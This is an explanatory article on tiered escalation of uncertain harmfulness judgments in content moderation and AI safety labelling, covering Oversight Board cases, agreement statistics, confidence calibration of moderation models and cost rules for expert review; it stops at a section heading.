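# Tiered escalation of uncertain harmfulness judgments to expert reviewers

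## Who judges harmful content, and what makes a judgment uncertain

Tiered escalation is a way of sorting large volumes of material into harmful and harmless when few people have the training to judge the hard cases. A cheap first tier, either an automated model or reviewers with general training, sees every item and decides most of them. Doubtful items go to a more expensive expert, such as a senior policy specialist, a clinician or a biosecurity scientist. Social media companies sort posts this way, and AI companies sort chatbot conversations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find and fix the failures. Every tier produces harmfulness judgments, which are decisions about whether a post, prompt, conversation or model output breaks a stated rule about harm.

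Review is tiered because of the volume of posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. That is four million posts per reviewer per month, so people can review only a small fraction of posts, and specialists only a small fraction of those.

### One reply, three tiers

In January 2024, a user of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, replied to a post about Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan. Kishida's party was caught up in a scandal over unreported fundraising income. The reply called for an explanation before the legislature and added "hah". Its hashtags combined insults about tax evasion and glasses with the phrase 死ね ("drop dead" or "die"). The Oversight Board described the history of this reply in its September 2024 decision, *Statements About the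 Japanese Prime Minister*. Meta's users can make a final appeal to the Board, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

An automated system usually scores such an item first. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the system works only from features of the post, such as whether it contains a sensitive word. Those features place the post in a type, and past human labels give an estimate of how harmful posts of that type are on average. The system commonly removes posts that score above an upper threshold, keeps those below a lower one, and queues the rest for human review. A hashtag wishing death on a politician belongs to a type that mixes jokes, abuse and the occasional real threat, so it would plausibly land in the middle. This reply skipped automated scoring because a user reported it, and Threads relied entirely on human reviewers for user reports at the time.

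AI now handles about half of the reviews that humans used to do at Meta, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). Meta also uses large language models for a second opinion on content already flagged for removal, according to the Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* describes older classifiers, more advanced AI and human reviewers working together for now.

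The second tier consists of generalists, whom Meta calls at-scale reviewers. Each gets the post, the report and internal guidelines, and returns a verdict and the name of any rule broken. The Kishida reply waited about three weeks in a backlog before a reviewer removed it for breaking the rule on violence and incitement, though the report had cited the rule on bullying. The user appealed, and a second reviewer came to the same conclusion. Both reviewers spoke Japanese and knew the local politics. But at-scale reviewers have no authority to assess whether a threat is meant or credible, and under their instructions a death phrase plus a target is enough to break the rule.

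Specialists make up the third tier. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, content normally goes from technology that is unsure to a review team with the right language and subject expertise, and then to subject matter experts on the company's operations or policy teams. The reply instead got a closer look only because the user appealed to the Board and the Board took the case. Reviewers have far more information on escalation. Meta's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* (2024) mentions how other users are engaging with the speech, how far it has spread and what sensitivities surround it. Escalated review also produces reasons along with a decision. This time Meta found that the phrase was figurative. It added that its bullying rule covers calls for a public figure's death only when the post purposefully exposes that person to the call, for example by tagging them. Its violence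 rule forbids the words "death to" a high-risk person, but the user had written "die". Meta restored the reply.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Judgments about harmfulness can be uncertain for four different reasons, and experts are much better at resolving some of them than others.

The first source of uncertainty is missing context. Whether a remark is bullying may depend on how two people know each other, and the post does not show that. Lykouris and Weng separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that remains however much data the system has, because the features it uses do not contain the answer. They then assume that a human reviewer sees the truth, which is optimistic because a specialist who reads the same few lines as a generalist lacks the same facts, and gains an advantage only by looking for them.

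In a case from Peru, a Facebook user posted a portrait of a well-known human rights defender in July 2024, altered so that blood ran down her face. The caption accused non-governmental organisations of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protest. A reviewer left the post up. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, Meta's policy experts later confirmed that decision without seeking the wider internal or outside input they might have sought had the post still been live. They took the picture to mean that she had blood on her hands. The Board unanimously overturned the decision in *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, observing that the blood came from her head, that her hands were not in the picture, and that an online search would have turned up the original smiling headshot.

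An expert's advantage is clearest when a reviewer lacks subject knowledge and the question has a factual answer that somebody knows. Linguists could tell the Board that Japanese speakers mostly use 死ね figuratively. People who follow Peruvian politics knew that the man who posted the portrait belonged to La Resistencia, a group with a record of intimidating and attacking its targets. A virologist can tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, which a generalist could not determine however long they spent on it.

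A judgment can be uncertain even when the facts are known, because the rule does not cover the case. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether quoting such language to teach people about it counts. They also studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters marked a chatbot's answer unsafe when it changed the subject instead of refusing. The safety experts' reference label was "safe", but the policy left it unclear whether changing the subject was an adequate response. Meta similarly acknowledges in *Helping reviewers make the right calls* that two reviewers can differ where its policies are not prescriptive enough. An expert can resolve such ambiguity only with the authority to decide what the rule means; otherwise, the expert's verdict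 is just one more interpretation. When the expert has that authority, a single escalation can settle many later items, because the lower tier can apply the new guidance.

The last source of uncertainty is a conflict of values. Removing the Kishida reply favours safety, while keeping it favours political speech, and further research into Japanese usage can't determine how much of one to give up for the other. Oesterling and colleagues found a similar conflict between groups of raters. Those with a college education judged a chatbot's suggestion of tea for a cough unsafe, while those with a high school education or less judged it safe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that culture matters even in general safety datasets that weren't designed to provoke cultural disagreement. An expert can use their authority to end such a dispute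 with a ruling, but this doesn't resolve the underlying disagreement.

Oesterling and colleagues admit that gaps and conflicts are hard to separate, because filling a gap often means choosing between values. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) divides cases more neatly into three kinds: all relevant principles point to one answer, at least two of them clash, or none is decisive. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found that clashing and indecisive principles were both frequent in data for aligning AI models. It also found that human annotators often departed from the principles even when these all pointed the same way. Some disagreement is just error. In the chatbot conversations, for example, some raters judged the whole exchange when their task was to judge only the model's reply. Clearer instructions would fix that error, so it doesn't require a specialist.

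Some experimental evidence supports treating the sources of uncertainty differently. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had 316 crowd workers classify short texts, put those who disagreed into small groups to discuss the case, and asked them afterwards why they had differed. The odds of reaching agreement were about one-ninth as high in groups where every member called the case subjective as in groups where nobody did. The same comparison for a fuzzy definition gave odds less than a quarter as high. Missing context and a need for expertise did not appear to be similar obstacles. However, the participants were lay people who named the cause after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) applies the same idea by giving judges more context for ambiguous items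 and having them deliberate on items that divide them, on the reasoning that either remedy can be wasted on the other problem.

On this view, the two reviewers of the Kishida reply knew enough about Japanese and Japan but were not allowed to use that knowledge. A third Japanese speaker working under the same instructions would probably have removed the reply again.

### Two kinds of error, and how to measure agreement

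Taking down the Kishida reply was a false positive (a harmless item judged harmful), and leaving up the Peruvian portrait was a false negative (a harmful item judged harmless). On a platform, people whose posts are wrongly judged harmful tend to complain. Somebody else has to notice a false negative, and even then the complaint may be ignored. The user who reported the portrait appealed, but Meta's system closed the appeal without a review. Meta told the Board that it does not count the posts it reviews as possible veiled threats, the category into which the Board put the portrait. In Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), the company adds that accuracy is hard to assess for such posts because the right answer depends on regional and historical circumstances.

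Where nobody knows the right answer, researchers often fall back on inter-rater agreement, meaning how often independent judges give the same verdict. As a raw percentage this is misleading when harmful items are rare. Suppose that two judges each read the same 1,000 items and each finds 30 of them harmful:

| | Judge B: harmful | Judge B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: harmful** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
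| **Judge A: harmless** | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 960 of 1,000 items, or 96%, but they agree on only 10 of the 50 items that at least one of them found harmful. Nearly all their agreement comes from items that both found clearly harmless.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with what the judges would reach by chance if each gave out the same number of "harmful" verdicts at random. By chance both would say "harmful" on 0.03 × 0.03 of the items and "harmless" on 0.97 × 0.97, which makes 0.942 in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

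(0.960 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the kappa for 96% agreement here is rather modest. If the judges had found half of the items harmful, the same 96% would have given a kappa of 0.92. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example with real data. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every eye fell into one category. When the categories were rearranged to be about equal in size, with the same 88% agreement, kappa rose to 0.77.

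This sensitivity has a drawback, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that kappa can be low simply because one outcome is very common, even when the judges rarely differ. Reports of a low kappa on rare harms should therefore include the underlying table. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which extends kappa to larger panels, also advises checking each category's contribution separately. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, works with any number of judges and with missing verdicts. None of these figures shows that the judges are right, even when they agree completely, as the two reviewers of the Kishida reply did.

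For graded scores, such as severity from 1 to 5, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between judges or random noise. It has several versions, including consistency and absolute agreement, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating them together. If one reviewer always scores a point higher than another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is lower, and the gap between the two figures reveals the bias. This bias matters for escalation because a fixed cut-off of, say, 4 would send up more of the stricter reviewer's items. A common guideline, used in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, counts values below 0.5 as poor, up to 0.75 as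 moderate, up to 0.9 as good and anything higher as excellent. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation drops when the items hardly differ.

### Acting on an item and labelling data

Harmfulness judgments are used to act on live items, by removing a post or blocking a conversation, and to label data for training or testing a model. On Meta's platforms, a single decision often serves both purposes. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, reviewers who decide on a post also train the company's technology to find similar ones.

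Mistakes have different consequences in live decisions and in training labels, though. A wrong live decision affects one post and the people concerned with it. The harm can be grave, as it might have been in Peru, but someone can appeal and the company can reverse the decision, whereas nobody appeals a training label. The Board warned that when reviewers remove figurative speech under a rigid rule, automation is likely to reproduce and amplify the mistake. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but mistakes that all stem from one rule do not, and a model can learn them as if they were the policy. The first tier also shapes the training data, because only the posts it sends for review get a human label.

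Oesterling and colleagues compared five language models as annotators on part of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and found that pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of items. They infer that a fresh set of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels. This estimate is rough because it assumes people would disagree about as often as the models did, and the models (from the GPT-4o and Qwen families) are well behind today's best. The new labels would also not necessarily be more accurate. Still, even a tenth of that disagreement rate would matter when the goal is a model that almost never fails.

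In a hypothetical test of 10,000 model outputs, 10 are truly harmful, a failure rate of 0.1%. The labellers miss 3 of the 10 and wrongly mark 0.5% of the harmless outputs, about 50, as harmful. More than 99% of their labels are right, but the test reports 57 failures, a rate of 0.57%, and most of these are false alarms. A perfect model would still have a reported failure rate of 0.5%, so the test could barely distinguish the two models. If specialists rechecked only the 57 flagged outputs and made no mistakes, they would remove the 50 false alarms, but the reported rate would drop to 0.07%, below the true rate, because the 3 missed failures are among the 9,943 outputs they didn't recheck.

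A false negative does more direct damage in training, because the model learns from an example of what the developer wants to prevent, labeled as acceptable. A few of these are tolerable if the model may fail one time in ten, but not if it is supposed never to fail. If the same reviewers also label the test data under the same rule, the test labels are likely to contain the same mistake, and the model is likely to pass anyway.

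## How uncertain items are identified

An expert can correct a wrong verdict only if the item reaches them, so a tiered system needs a rule for which items to escalate. Six triggers are common: two raters disagree, a rater says they are unsure, a model's confidence is low, several models give different verdicts, the possible harm is severe, or a user appeals. A good trigger sends the expert many wrong verdicts and few right ones, because the expert has to review every escalated item.

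### Disagreement between raters

The simplest method is to have two people judge every item independently and escalate the items on which they disagree. If each person is wrong on 10% of items and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of items (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and are both wrong on 1%. An expert who settled every disagreement correctly would cut the error rate from 10% to 1%, but every item would need a second label and nearly a fifth would also need an expert's label. In practice, mistakes are often related. The two reviewers who removed the reply about Kishida made the same mistake because they followed the same instruction, so comparing their verdicts would not have revealed it.

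Disputes are also common. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit of volunteer Reddit moderators in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments, with a kappa of 0.46. In two such audits, moderators' verdicts differed from what had happened to the comment 26% and 28% of the time.

The more raters judge each item, the less often they all agree. Five independent raters who are each wrong 10% of the time will disagree on 41% of items. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, describe four moderation datasets. In three of them, about six raters judged each item, and they were unanimous on 36% of items for violence, 11% for acceptability and 2% for hate speech. In the fourth, 32 raters judged each item for offensiveness and were unanimous on 0.5%. Unanimity is harder on the four- and five-point scales these raters used than on a yes-or-no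 question, but a rule that escalated every disagreement would still send most of each dataset for further review.

The choice of raters also matters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected about 32,000 ratings of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images from people recruited evenly across 30 demographic groups, and found an inter-rater reliability of only 0.24. For *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation classifier for Singapore, three crowd workers labelled each of 11,997 texts. Their agreement was low overall but above 85% in less contentious categories such as self-harm and violence. A single escalation rule for all categories would therefore send experts mostly contentious items, where part of the disagreement is a conflict of values that expertise can't resolve. Escalating only items on which raters are more evenly split, or setting a different rule for each category, would make better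 use of the experts' time.

### A rater's own doubt

Asking raters to say when they are unsure costs much less than collecting a second label. Workers who labelled texts for LionGuard could answer "I Don't Know" if they did not understand a text. Venire, the review tool that Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit, lets moderators send a case to a panel of fellow moderators, who decide it by vote.

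*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which raters' confidence was usually reliable, and one in which using it made the combined labels more accurate. It also cites evidence that unskilled raters tend to overestimate themselves. Escalating items when raters report doubt therefore works for gaps they notice, such as unfamiliar slang or a conversation missing its first half. It fails when a generalist mistakes a dangerous laboratory protocol for ordinary chemistry and so has no doubt to report.

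An "unsure" button is more useful if it records a reason. A rater who cannot read the dialect and a rater who understands the post but cannot tell whether the rule covers it need help from different colleagues.

### Two ways to read a model's confidence

When the first tier is a language model, it can produce a confidence score with every verdict for almost no extra computation. One method uses token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. If the prompt offers two answers, (A) to flag the item and (B) to leave it, the developer can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the model is about to answer and rescale them to add up to one. The larger of the two is the confidence score. Alternatively, the developer can prompt the model to write a number, say from 1 to 10, next to its verdict.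 This stated confidence is cruder, but it can be used with the commercial models that do not provide token probabilities.

Either score can be judged separately on its calibration and its error ranking. A score is well calibrated if it matches the share of verdicts that are correct, so that 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. It has good error ranking if wrong verdicts get lower scores than right ones. For example, two models might each judge 100 items and get 80 right. The first gives every verdict 80% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which items to review. The second gives 99% to each correct verdict and 98% to each mistake. Those scores are poorly calibrated, but an expert who reads the 20 lowest-scoring items will find every error.

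Calibration matters when the review threshold is a probability, as in a policy of reviewing every verdict that is less than 90% likely to be right. If experts have time for only a fixed number of items, error ranking matters because the system must pick the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

The usual measure of poor calibration is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin. A value of 0.17 means confidence differs from accuracy by 17 percentage points on average.

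### Why temperature scaling does not find more errors

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for an overconfident model. Let *d* be the difference between the raw scores that the model gives to "A" and "B" before it turns them into probabilities. The verdict depends only on whether *d* is positive or negative, and the confidence depends only on its size:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|d| / T))

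The temperature *T* is normally 1. To calibrate the model, a developer takes some items with known answers and finds the value of *T* that makes the probabilities fit them best. For an overconfident model this is above 1, which pulls every confidence towards 50%. With *T* = 6, three items with score differences of 3, 6 and 12 change as follows:

| Score difference | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 6 |
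|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 73.1% |
| 12 | 99.999% | 88.1% |

The new figures may be much more accurate, but the order of the items is the same. If an expert can read only one of the three, it will be the same top item in both cases. The verdicts don't change either, because dividing *d* by a positive number never changes its sign.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the general point that a correction preserving the order of the scores leaves the same items below any given cut, and so the same errors above it. They note a small exception for temperature scaling with more than two categories. Confidence in the top category then depends on the scores of all the others, so a new temperature can reorder some items, and other researchers have measured slight gains from this. Corrections that group scores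 into a few bins can make matters worse, because all the items in a bin are tied and the choice among them is random.

Better ranking requires new information about each item. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on an image dataset with 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most, because the networks tended to disagree on the items they got wrong. Bachar and colleagues took another approach for content moderation, training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model succeeds, the original confidence scores omitted usable information.

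### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures calibration and error ranking on the same moderation decisions. The test combines seven public benchmarks: BeaverTails (harmful chatbot answers), XSTest (harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with harmful counterparts), Ethics (everyday moral judgments), WildGuard (prompts that include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards), Aegis (a detailed list of harms), ToxiChat (offensive dialogue) and ToxiGen (veiled statements about social groups). Hu took about 200 items from each, half of them harmful, for about 1,400 in total. Six general-purpose models judged all the items, and four guard models, which are trained specifically for moderation, judged all but those from Ethics.

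Among the general models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. All six were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

Hu then ranked the verdicts by token probability, set aside the least confident ones for review, and measured the error rate on the rest, called the selective risk. The last column below, calculated from Hu's figures, shows the share of each model's mistakes that fell in the reviewed half. Choosing items at random would give 50%.

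| Model | Calibration error, before → after scaling | Error with no review | Error on the rest, 20% reviewed | Error on the rest, 50% reviewed | Mistakes in the reviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 → 0.038 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 → 0.037 | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 → 0.051 | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.198 → 0.035 | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
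| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 → 0.048 | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 → 0.118 | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

Sending the least confident half of items to reviewers cuts the error on the remaining items by more than half for Gemma-2-9B and by two-thirds for Qwen2.5-32B. The reduction is much smaller for OLMo-2-7B, although its calibration error before scaling was as low as Qwen2.5-32B's. Comparing these two models on calibration alone would therefore have made them seem equally suited to escalation.

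Every model in the table was right more than half the time, so a perfect ranking would have left no errors in the unreviewed half. Even the best model got about one in 23 of its most confident verdicts wrong, which is poor for a system that is meant never to fail.

The type of error that remains also matters. OLMo's calibration error was 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on harmless ones, which suggests that many of its remaining mistakes are harmful items it classified as safe with high confidence. Llama's calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, so its remaining mistakes are probably mostly false alarms.

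For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but ranked errors worse, probably because a ten-step scale produces many ties. Hu also had each model answer five times and used the agreement among its answers as a confidence score. This score also ranked errors worse than token probability in every case.

The guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated, but two of them missed a lot:

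| Model | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so the model passes much of the content labeled harmful in the other benchmarks. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same name, which inflates their results.

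Safety-Flag is a small test of mostly small, older open models, which are far weaker than today's best. Its items are single-turn and in English, so it provides little evidence about long conversations or other languages. Half of the items are harmful, whereas harm is rare in live traffic. If Gemma's rates of false alarms and misses carried over to traffic in which 1% of items are harmful, its overall error rate would be about 27% instead of 17%, and nearly all the errors would be false alarms. Answers are scored against the benchmarks' own labels, some of which are doubtful. When two stronger models relabelled a sample of 150 items, their agreement with the existing labels (kappa) was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis. The prompt's wording also affected the results. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma went from missing 6% of the immoral actions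 in Ethics to missing 46%.

### Where confidence is least reliable

Confidence scores are hard to rely on in red-teaming because attacks produce text unlike anything in the judge's training or validation data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human-verified labels on the outputs of models under attack, and found that the judges often did little better than chance. The researchers labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right but includes the cases that decide whether an attack counts as a success. The paper also cites earlier work in which guard models were overconfident, especially on attacks and on the outputs of unfamiliar models. A low-confidence trigger would then escalate fewer items just when the judge was making more mistakes.

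Lai and colleagues found a related problem when they tested four models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary posts. All four became less certain as human raters disagreed more, as a confidence trigger requires. But when a model gave a label that no human rater had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Confidence may therefore be better for finding items that divide people than items that only the model gets wrong.

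### Disagreement among several models

Another way to find confident mistakes is to give each item to several models and escalate those they label differently. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. They measured disagreement by vote entropy, which is zero when all the models choose the same label and rises as the votes spread out. Accuracy fell as disagreement rose. Two experts then labelled a selection of the disputed remarks and gave their reasons, and a model used these to rewrite the labelling instructions. With the new instructions, the models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with instructions that the experts had refined by hand over six months. The study did not test judgments of harm, and the two experts already knew the data well, but the result suggests that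 reviewing remarks on which models disagree is a good use of an expert's time.

The models should come from different developers. A study by He and colleagues had four models label the same remarks in the role of each of two experts and with no role. Agreement (kappa) was 0.68 to 0.90 between two roles played by the same model, but 0.48 to 0.64 between different models in the same role, so changing the role changed the labels less than changing the model did. Two copies of the older GPT-4o also debated 336 remarks on which the experts had first disagreed, each copy starting from one expert's original label. They reached the experts' eventual consensus only about half the time, so debate between models was no substitute for an expert, at least with this older model.

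*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that disagreement among models varies with the safety criterion. The models were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. One cut-off for all categories would therefore escalate very different shares of each. Agreement between models also does not guarantee a correct verdict. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of financial text, a human rejected the shared verdict of two models on about 11% of a 64-item sample.

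### Predicting which items experts will dispute

All of these methods need a judgment on an item before they can identify it as uncertain. A model can instead learn to predict from the item itself whether people will disagree about it, so that difficult items go straight to an expert or a panel.

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) studied how to predict disagreement between doctors. They used photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist on more than 20% of the photographs. Raghu and colleagues proved that the obvious method, training a classifier to predict the grade and treating a spread-out prediction as a sign of dispute, exaggerates disagreement whenever doctors have information that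 the model lacks.

A simplified case shows why. Two groups of patients have identical photographs. In one group the medical history makes every doctor diagnose the disease, and in the other it makes every doctor rule it out. The doctors never disagree about any patient. A classifier that sees only the photograph can do no better than 50% for everybody. The chance that two doctors differ, if each diagnoses the disease with probability *p*, is

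1 − p² − (1 − p)²

With *p* = 0.5 this gives 0.5, the highest possible value, so the system would send all of these patients for a second opinion. A model trained on the observed disagreements would predict zero. The classifier's method averages over the hidden histories and then computes disagreement, whereas direct prediction computes each patient's disagreement and then averages. Because the formula's curve bends downwards, averaging first can never give a lower figure and usually gives a higher one.

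A moderation classifier given only the message "I'm going to kill you" may assign equal probability to a joke and a threat, while reviewers who read the whole thread agree each time on which it is.

In practice, direct prediction was only modestly better than classification. Raghu and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed case scores higher than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing gives 50%. Direct prediction reached 78.1%, compared with 73.4% for a plain classifier and 76.6% for an improved one. The researchers also tested the models on photographs that three specialists had discussed before agreeing on a grade. The models had to find the cases in which the most common individual grade differed from the agreed one. This is closer to the task in escalation, because a more careful look changes the answer for these patients. The best direct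 predictor scored 81.0% and the best classifier 79.0%.

Direct prediction needs training items with several labels each, and *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that such labels are often missing. Koshy and colleagues avoid this need by learning how each moderator tends to decide. Their method requires knowing who made each past decision, but it doesn't need several people to have judged the same post. Venire then predicts every team member's vote on a new case and recommends a panel when the predicted votes are split. In simulations on a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. The simulations also used a smaller dataset, closer to what a volunteer team would have, in which crowd workers applied a real Reddit rule. There, 60% of cases had to go to a panel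 to get a similar result.

Other systems predict disagreement and harm together. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains one model to judge whether a comment is toxic and to estimate how much raters would disagree about it, and uses both outputs to decide which comments need human review. A disagreement predictor trained for one rule is unlikely to work for another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six general features of texts across many labelling tasks and found that only length was significantly related to human disagreement, with people disagreeing more about longer texts. It concludes that a useful predictor must account for where each task draws the lines between its categories.

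Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, compared how well several triggers picked out the quarter of posts with the most disagreement among human raters, using the same 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset. A single model's stated confidence was the weakest signal, with an AUC of 61%. Repeated answers from one model reached 64%. Five copies of a small model, each told to stress a different concern (harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law), reached 66%.

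The five copies also wrote out their reasons, and Wawer and Chudziak measured how similar these were, reasoning that judges who notice the same things in a post but reach different verdicts are probably weighing values differently. Using the reasons as well as the votes raised the AUC to 72%, close to the 73% of a predictor trained on human disagreement. The copies split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 posts, which is far too many to escalate. Only 127 of these splits came with similar reasons, and human raters disagreed most about those 127. The method had no advantage when all five copies had identical instructions.

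By contrast, He and colleagues found that roles made little difference, perhaps because they drew their roles from two experts' doctoral theses, while Wawer and Chudziak gave their copies conflicting priorities. The more serious limit for escalation is that Wawer and Chudziak targeted posts that divide raters, which are not always the posts that the first tier gets wrong. They did not test whether sending the chosen posts to professional moderators would improve any decisions.

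### Severity

An item may need expert review even when a model is confident that it is harmless, because a mistake could do so much harm. Suppose a model estimates a 2% chance that one chatbot answer contains working instructions for making a pathogen, and a 40% chance that another contains a forbidden insult. A trigger based on confidence escalates only the second answer. If missing the instructions would be 1,000 times as harmful as missing the insult, the expected harm from letting the first answer through is 50 times as great (0.02 × 1,000 against 0.4 × 1).

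Hu uses a similar calculation to compare whole models. If a share π of items is harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per item is

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

When 1% of items are harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo-2-7B has a weighted error of 0.10 per item and Gemma-2-9B has 0.27, because OLMo raises far fewer false alarms. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, OLMo's weighted error rises to 0.64 and Gemma's to 0.34, which makes Gemma the better choice.

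A severity trigger catches rare, grave errors that confidence alone would miss among millions of routine verdicts. It also escalates many harmless items, because text about a dangerous subject resembles dangerous text. Gemma flagged 34% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, and Llama flagged 97%. The trigger also depends on the first tier recognising the subject. A request phrased so innocently that the model doesn't detect its connection with weapons will get a low severity score as well as high confidence.

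### Appeals

Appeals can catch mistakes even when the first-tier reviewers were confident and agreed with each other, as with the reply about Kishida. The person appealing may also supply facts that no reviewer had, such as what a phrase means among friends.

Appeals are slow, however, and come only after the decision has taken effect. They depend on people knowing that they can appeal and thinking it worth the trouble. They also do little to catch false negatives, especially in private chatbot conversations. A user who asked for dangerous instructions and received them has no reason to appeal, and there may be nobody else to report the mistake.

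## When an expert's judgment is worth its cost

Uncertainty and severity help identify items for expert review, but neither is enough to show that a review is worth paying for. Even when an item is very uncertain, a review adds little if the expert would probably make the same mistake, and some mistakes do too little harm to justify the expense.

### The escalation rule

Suppose the first tier's verdict on an item is wrong with probability *p*, an expert's verdict would be wrong with probability *e*, a wrong verdict costs *C* and a review costs *R*. Letting the first verdict stand costs *pC* on average. Escalating costs *R* + *eC*, because the platform pays for the review and still bears the expert's mistakes. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

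C × (p − e) > R

The left side is the loss that the expert can be expected to prevent. Here are two items for which an error costs $50 and a review costs $5:

| | First-tier error probability | Expert error probability | Expected loss prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | $50 × 0.35 = $17.50 | Escalate |
| Item 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | $50 × 0.05 = $2.50 | Keep the first verdict |

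Item 1 might be a threat in a dialect that the expert speaks, and item 2 a joke about a politician that experts disagree about as much as anyone else does. If only one item could be reviewed, a trigger based only on the first tier's confidence would escalate item 2, and that review would lose $2.50 on average. Reviewing item 2 is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $100.

The cost of a review includes the expert's pay and any harm done while the item waits. A ruling can also help decide other items. If a ruling on item 2 would settle three similar items that the first tier finds equally hard, the loss prevented rises to $10 and the review is worth its cost.

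### Chow's reject option

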